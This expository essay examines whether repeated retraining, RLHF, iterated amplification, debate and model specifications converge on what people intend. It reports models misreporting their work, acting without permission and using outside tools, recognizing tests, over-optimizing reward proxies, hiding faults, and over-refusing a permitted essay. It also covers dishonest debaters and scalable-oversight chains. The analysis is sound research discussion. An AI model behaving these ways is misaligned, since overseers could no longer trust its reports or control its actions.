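A model is stable if it does at least as well as any other on the data that it produces, so retraining on those data cannot improve it. The best model is the one with the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining settles on a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning roughly that it always curves upward by at least a fixed amount. They prove this by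 showing that retraining is a contraction. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the best model need not be stable.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the stable model can be the worst one, even if the loss is strongly convex. To see how, suppose a shop decides what share *s* of a shelf to give a product. Customers buy less of what they see less, so demand is 0.8*s*. Profit is *s* × demand − *s*²/2, where the last term is the cost of the space. For any fixed demand, the most profitable share equals the demand, so each time the shop updates its plan, it sets *s* to the demand it just observed.

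| Round | Share of the shelf | Profit if demand had stayed the same | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.205 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.131 | 0.079 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shop starts with the best possible share, and every change looks like an improvement when judged by the latest data. But actual profit falls each time, and the limit is the least profitable share. The process is a contraction with *k* = 0.8, so it would converge to that share from any starting point.

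Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable models must be close to the best one if the data change only slightly in response to the model. Whether retraining leads to a good model therefore depends on how strongly the model affects its data, and the loss on the latest data doesn't measure that.

Their result relies on measuring changes in a model by its parameters, which is awkward for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead assumes that the data depend on a network's predictions. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units make the same predictions, so they produce the same data.

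### Training on a model's own output

Suppose a model is a bell curve, with a mean and a variance (a measure of its spread). The first curve is the true one. In each round, we draw 100 samples from the current curve, fit a new curve to them and discard the samples. The new variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie a little closer to their own mean than to the curve's mean, so the expected variance falls by 1 percent a round. It is 37 percent of the original after 100 rounds and 0.7 percent after 500.

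Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance still tends to 0 with probability 1. The expected variance stays constant because a few runs with enormous variances keep the average up.

| | Expected variance, dividing by 100 | Median, dividing by 100 | Expected variance, dividing by 99 | Median, dividing by 99 |
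|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 rounds | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| After 500 rounds | 0.7% | 0.004% | 100% | 0.6% |

The variance shrinks because the changes multiply. A rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original value. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so rare large values affect its expected value less. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that this expected value shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round, even with the correction.

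So the model ends up producing a single number. It needn't be the true mean, because the mean also drifts a little in each round. If we divide by 100, the expected squared error in the mean adds up to

(1/100) × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1

times the original variance. In the end, the model is typically as far from the true mean as one random sample from the original curve would be. If we ran the whole process again, we would almost certainly get a different number. By total variation, the metric on probabilities used for merging of opinions, there isn't even a limit. Every bell curve gives that exact number a probability of 0, while the supposed limit gives it 1.

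Drawing more samples in each round helps if their number grows fast enough. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance falls toward 0 unless the sum of 1 divided by each round's sample size is finite. Samples of 100, 400, 900, 1,600 and so on meet this condition, but samples of 100, 200, 300, 400 and so on don't. Even in the second case, the variance falls slowly. If we estimate it by dividing by the sample size in each round, its expected value is still about 87 percent of the original after a million rounds.

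We can also keep all the old samples and add 100 new ones in each round, and *Context Collapse* finds that this steady growth is enough to prevent collapse. Each new batch then has less influence on the mean than the last. If we ignore small changes in the variance, the expected squared error in the mean tends to

(1/100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = (1/100) × π²/6,

or about 0.016 times the original variance, instead of 1. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) proves that, for large samples and under certain assumptions, other ways of fitting models behave like a process of this simple kind. The model no longer collapses, but it still settles slightly off target, because the only real data are the first 100 samples.

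New real data can remove that error too. If half the samples added in each round come from the true curve, an early error in the mean shrinks to about a tenth of its size after 100 rounds. If only one new sample in ten is real, about two-thirds of the error is left after 100 rounds. In both cases, the error eventually disappears.

The share of real samples can even tend to 0, as long as it does so slowly enough. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies bell curves fitted to a growing mixture of real and generated samples, with no labels to tell them apart.

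The percentages don't carry over to a language model, which is far more complicated than a bell curve, but the reason for the drift is general. Once nothing from outside enters the process, its errors go uncorrected. Peirce's column of numbers for the cube root of 2 could recover from a slip because the target was built into its rule, whereas the rule here refers only to the latest curve.

### Gains on a proxy

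Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. This score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training improves in place of the specification.

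In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when training optimizes a proxy reward too much. They needed to know the true reward, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized answers for a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

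One of their methods was to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. They found that the gain in true reward roughly followed the formula

gain = *d* × (α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original model's answers, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would rise to 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, then fall back to 0 at *d* = 5. The best place to stop is along the way, as it was for the model that reached 200 words and kept going.

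An obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this in simulations, again with a known reward model in place of people. Over-optimization decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true reward. But the improvements began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

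Repeated correction did bring the proxy nearer the target, which is encouraging. The leveling off suggests that the process has a limit short of the target, but a few rounds can't establish what that limit is, because slow progress would look much the same. Restarting each round from the original model instead of the latest one was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimization. It lets the comparisons and the reward model improve over the rounds without the language model building on its own earlier mistakes.

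Researchers can measure the distance to the target in a simulation like this only because they chose the target. Outside the laboratory, people have to use their judgment to specify the target.

### A successor that fell short

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe.

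The report doesn't name the predecessor, but it was probably GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI had begun to release earlier that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when tested without the released product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the news reports give none for GPT-6.1 Astra, so we can't say how much of the earlier improvement it lost.

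A sequence can still converge after one step backward, but that step shows that training a more capable successor doesn't automatically produce a model closer to the specification, even when the developer is testing for that.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. She told the Journal that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. If one model stays within scope better than another but is lazier, we can't say which is nearer the specification until we decide how much each behavior matters. OpenAI could withhold the model without deciding this, because it only needed a minimum standard for each kind of behavior, and the model missed the standards for scope and honest reporting.

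According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to investigate the regression and keep refining the underlying model. On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's finding that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The card does not compare them with the model that OpenAI had withheld.

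GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores aren't enough to establish that, because they don't show how the models behave when they think nobody is testing them. But he is right that models with equal scores may behave differently. If a model acts differently when it recognizes a test, its scores could converge on the specification while its behavior in ordinary use does not.

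## Can repeated oversight converge on what people intend?

Repeated oversight can converge even if nobody has written the target as a reward function, and we can prove this in idealized cases. But the limit depends on how the overseers judge, so it may differ from what people intend. People may also have no single intention. Researchers who tested a leading AI company's written specification found that it contradicted itself in places and left many choices open.

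### Iterated amplification

Some tasks are too hard for a person to do or even judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training an AI system, X, on such tasks by having a person, H, split them into easier ones. To answer a question, H asks several smaller questions, copies of X answer them, and H combines the answers. H and the copies together are the amplified system.

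Training has four parts, which run at the same time:

- H answers some questions with X's help, and the developers record each step.
- A second model learns from these records to imitate H's part, so that H doesn't have to answer every question.
- This model and X together answer many more questions.
- X learns to give the same answers directly.

At first X answers at random, so H gets only the easiest questions right, the ones H can answer without help. X learns those answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the process as repeatedly training a model to imitate an amplified version of itself.

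If all goes well, X ends up approximating "an exponentially large team of copies of H". We can picture the team as a tree, with H at the top consulting copies of herself, who consult further copies. If everyone consults three others, a tree with ten levels below H contains 88,573 people.

Suppose X imitates the amplified system perfectly in each round. After one round, X gives H's answer to every question that she can answer alone. After two, it also gives her answer to every question that she can answer by combining those answers, and so on. For each question with a finite tree, X eventually settles on the tree's answer, whatever it answered at the start. This is pointwise convergence, and it requires no distance between systems.

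The answers to other questions may never settle. If H answers "Can we trust this system?" by asking X the same question and reversing its answer, the answer changes every round. If she repeats X's answer instead, X's random first answer becomes permanent.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, with a short program in place of H. In one, X had to find where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. The program split this into two runs of half as many shuffles, plus one more shuffle if the number was odd. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples.

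These results show that the process can work without an external reward. But as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't establish whether people can split up real problems. They also don't establish whether the tree's answers are what H intends. For example, if H forgets to ask how a transit system would affect disabled passengers, every copy of her will forget too.

### What a basin of attraction requires

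Small faults could also build up as systems help train their successors. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argues that some systems would tend to correct such faults. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible system tends to become more corrigible, and that corrigibility therefore marks out "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes".

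Most agents with a distorted version of their overseer's preferences would pass the distortion on to any successor they built. A corrigible agent would instead try to give its successor the overseer's own preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows the overseer would want its approximation of them to improve. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

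In mathematics, a dynamical system is a set of states and a rule that turns each state into the next. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which repeatedly applying the rule leads towards that state. Suppose the states are numbers and the rule is to square them. Starting from 0.9, we get 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03, which approach 0. Starting from 1.1, we get 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and 21.1, which grow without bound. The basin of 0 contains every number between −1 and 1. The number 1 also stays the same when squared, but if we start even slightly above or below it, repeated squaring takes us further away.

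To establish Christiano's claim, someone would have to specify the possible systems and the rule that produces each successor, then show that the rule leads from every sufficiently corrigible system to acceptable ones. The rule is hard to specify because it includes the training method, the overseers' decisions and the current system's help, all of which change as systems become more capable. Developers would also have to build a first system inside the basin, and no later change could be large enough to move its successors outside it.

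Christiano calls his argument "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes to a system would push it out of the basin of attraction. He also says that some kinds of deference have no such basin. If an agent defers to its overseer only because they share long-term values, a slight difference in values could turn them into adversaries.

Part of his argument is true by definition. He considers an agent that acts on its overseers' short-term preferences, including their preference that it be corrigible. If they are unhappy with how corrigible it is, it has "by construction" misjudged what they want. We can infer from this what such an agent would be like, but not whether training would produce one.

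The researcher Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially nobody has tested this idea.

### Faults that tests don't reveal

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a blog post, accepts that repeated testing and repair would fix the visible faults, but argues that the process would then stall before fixing the most important ones. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can fix every leak they find on the lake, but to prepare for the storm they need a theory of how the ocean differs.

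A desire that made no difference during testing might matter once an AI system has helped to run large research projects, improved itself and thought at length about its own goals. Developers could also hide a fault by training against examples of it, since the system might learn only to pass the tests.

One reply is that every fault developers fix still improves the odds. That is true, according to the post, but the benefit will probably level off quickly. Another reply is that developers could make the changes slowly and keep testing throughout. The post's counterargument is that a system capable enough to discover that it doesn't want correction could also hide this.

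This is a strong objection to inferring convergence from test results. The post's conclusion that this path is almost certain to fail is less secure. It rests on imagining possible faults and estimating how likely they are, which the post says could exaggerate the risk.

Christiano quotes a related worry from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. A system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the principle of corrigibility. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons rather than be a principle it examines. He also expects more capable systems to be better at predicting their overseers' objections. That seems right, but a system that predicts an objection perfectly may still not want to avoid it.

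### When each round adds new errors

A simple model shows what happens when oversight corrects old errors while training introduces new ones. Suppose each round multiplies the error by *k* and then adds *d*:

next error = *k* × current error + *d*.

The table starts from an error of 0.5, on a scale with no upper limit.

| Rounds | *k* = 0.8, *d* = 0.02 | *k* = 1, *d* = 0.02 | *k* = 0.8, *d* = 0.02 ÷ round number |
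|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 0.6 | 0.189 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.7 | 0.070 |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.9 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 1.5 | 0.002 |

In the first case the error settles at *d*/(1 − *k*) = 0.1, where each round removes a fifth of the error, or 0.02, and then adds 0.02 back. With *k* = 1, oversight corrects nothing and the error grows without bound. The error tends to zero only in the last case, where each round adds less error than the one before.

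In amplification, errors can also multiply from one level of the tree to the next. In the shuffling task, each answer depends on two smaller answers. If an error in either one makes the result wrong, and imitation adds an error of 1 percent, then *k* is about 2 and *d* is 0.01. If X answers 99 percent of questions correctly when there are two or three shuffles, it answers only about 73 percent correctly when there are 32 to 63, four levels up. To bring *k* below 1, H would have to correct more than half of the wrong answers she receives.

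We can show that a process will stay within acceptable limits without using numbers, though we need them to say how far from the target it will settle or how long it will take. If we can describe a region of acceptable systems, and show that every system in it produces a successor that is also in it, then a process that starts in the region will stay there. Christiano has this kind of argument in mind when he suggests treating failures as separate events instead of worrying about slight deviations.

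Staying in a region is weaker than converging, because the systems could keep moving around inside it forever. To prove convergence without distances, we would need a series of shrinking regions around the target, like the spheres around the truth discussed earlier. Christiano's claim that corrigible systems remain corrigible requires only one region, but his claim that they become more corrigible requires a ranking or a series of regions.

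The guarantee also has to be very reliable. If there is a 1 percent chance of leaving the region in each round, the chance of still being in it after 100 rounds is about 37 percent. If the chance of leaving instead falls each round, from 1 percent to 1/4 of a percent, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of never leaving is about 98 percent.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used the same multiplication to study chains in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one. They estimated the chance of success at each step from games between language models. Debate did best of their four games when the final system was much stronger than the first overseer, but its success rate was barely above the 50% a judge could get by guessing. The calculation assumes the steps are independent, but errors might reinforce or offset one another.

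### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person picks the winner. One debater supports its answer with smaller claims, and the other chooses one to attack. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the person to check.

A dishonest debater can make this fail. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but no one knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

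*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead has Bob assign a probability to each of Alice's smaller claims. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability he has got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one claim in ten is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 9/10 chance of being true. Any claim Alice picks will probably be true, in which case Bob is off by only 1/10 and she gains very little.

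For an honest Alice to be sure of winning, she must know the answers to her smaller claims, and her argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a small chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a fixed number. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with *ρ* = 4. Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average gains even if her argument is unstable, and he needs only moderately more computing power than she does.

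The resulting guarantee has demanding conditions. It covers only equilibria in which Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob responds to it. If *ρ* = 4 and the argument goes three levels deep, Alice must know the answers to all but about one question in 25,600, and her arguments must be stable equally often, to guarantee that 95 percent of her answers are correct. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

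*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces this average guarantee with one for each question. Alice again splits her claim, and Bob first checks whether a few mistakes could overturn it. If she claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, one mistake could overturn the claim, so she loses immediately. If she claims that two-thirds support her but the majority actually don't, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she cites. Bob can pick one of the cited papers at random, and the debate continues about that paper.

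In general, Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false claim at each level, so he has at least a 1/*ρᵈ* chance of exposing a false answer after *d* levels. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. About 190 debates would then have a 95 percent chance of exposing a false answer, whereas checking every paper at every level would take 970,299 checks. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments and can't look at how people reach them.

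These theorems describe what happens when the debaters play well, but developers still have to train them to do so. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should center on learning. An AI system that seems to solve a kind of problem thought to be intractable has probably learned something about the cases that actually arise, so worst-case difficulty may be the wrong thing to study.

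The theorems also assume that people answer the final, simple questions correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If people share a mistaken opinion about the simple questions, better debates will lead more reliably to the wrong answer. Another problem is that honest debaters who follow the rules may still disclose information they shouldn't, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns.

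The experimental evidence is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and AI judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries, and only the human judges corrected themselves. Judges who started out less confident benefited more, and judgments made with high confidence after the debate were more reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favorable to AI judges, but on a different task, where the judge decides how to reward a proposed answer to a problem. Neither result gives the value of *k* over many rounds of oversight, which we would need to predict a limit.

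### Is there one target?

So far we have assumed the overseers have one target in mind. Some AI companies write down how they want their models to behave, so we can check whether those documents describe a single target.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write requests that set two values from a list of 3,307 against each other. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favored each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on over 70,000.

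Those figures don't show that any single document is flawed, because the companies have different aims and the scenarios were designed to cause conflict. In a more informative test, Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, using three AI models as judges. All five models failed in 0.7 percent of the scenarios where they mostly agreed and in 9.7 percent of those where they disagreed most.

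Some of these failures come from contradictions in the specification, which tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. If a request could serve either legitimate research or a dangerous purpose, every answer may break one of the rules. In other cases the specification allows too much. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all the models refused, but only some suggested safer means of protection. The judges passed all the answers.

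Pairs of judges agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of answers. They disagreed, for example, about whether a science curriculum is accurate if it leaves out evolution at a parent's request but contains no false statements.

We can treat a specification as a set of acceptable behaviors, just as we treated a theory as a set of possible worlds. If the specification contradicts itself, the set can be empty, which leaves nothing to converge on. If it leaves choices open, the set has many members, and a model can satisfy it forever without settling on one. If readers interpret it differently, each has a different set. But not every failure shows a fault in the specification. All five models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification seems to allow it, and they may have done so because similar training gave them the same habit.

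The documents also change. OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times, including a major revision in February 2025. Anthropic published a list of principles for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind its principles.

A moving target adds to the error. If *k* is 0.8, training adds 0.02 to the error in each round, and each revision moves the target by up to 0.03, then the error could settle as high as 0.25, instead of 0.1 with a fixed target. If the revisions shrink toward zero, this extra error disappears. But the revisions might still settle on a document that doesn't describe what people want.

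### Idealized reflection

We could instead define the target as what people would want after thinking about it long enough. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a powerful AI system the goal of doing what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. The system would follow these wishes only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges".

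Arbital's later explanation, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, includes a wish in the target to the extent that most existing people would share it after such reflection. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else. In LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition*, the AI repeatedly predicts what people would want and keeps the desires that converge.

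On this definition, idealized reflection trivially converges on the target, because the target leaves out every desire that doesn't converge. Suppose that as two people reflect, they both come to want to cure malaria, disagree permanently about eating meat, and never stop changing their minds about whether to settle other planets. The target then includes only curing malaria. If they agreed about nothing, the target would be empty, and reflection would still converge on it by definition.

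Deciding by majority can also produce contradictions. Suppose that after reflection one person wants a new hospital and a new school, another wants only the hospital, and a third wants only the school. Most of them want the hospital and most want the school, but most don't want both, so the majority's wishes can't all be satisfied. Keeping only what everyone wants avoids the contradiction, but here it would leave neither building.

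The result may also depend on how people reflect. Someone who hears an argument for equality before an argument for liberty might end up with different values than someone who hears them in the opposite order. If reflection always brought people's values closer together by at least a fixed proportion, the contraction theorem could be used to show that they have a single end point. But we would first need to define a distance between sets of values, and then find evidence that reflection has this effect.

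Peirce's definition of truth raises a similar problem, but he could say that the world outside us pushes inquirers towards the same opinion. Philosophers disagree about whether anything similar pushes people towards the same values. If nothing does, how much people would agree after reflection depends on human psychology and on how they reflect.

Even if reflection would lead everyone to the same values, training might not lead an AI system to them. Arbital presents Yudkowsky's proposal as suitable only for developers who are already extremely confident that they can align a system with a complicated target. These developers could not check the result against the target, because nobody can carry out the idealized reflection. They would have to rely on predictions of what people would want, including predictions made by the AI system they were trying to check.
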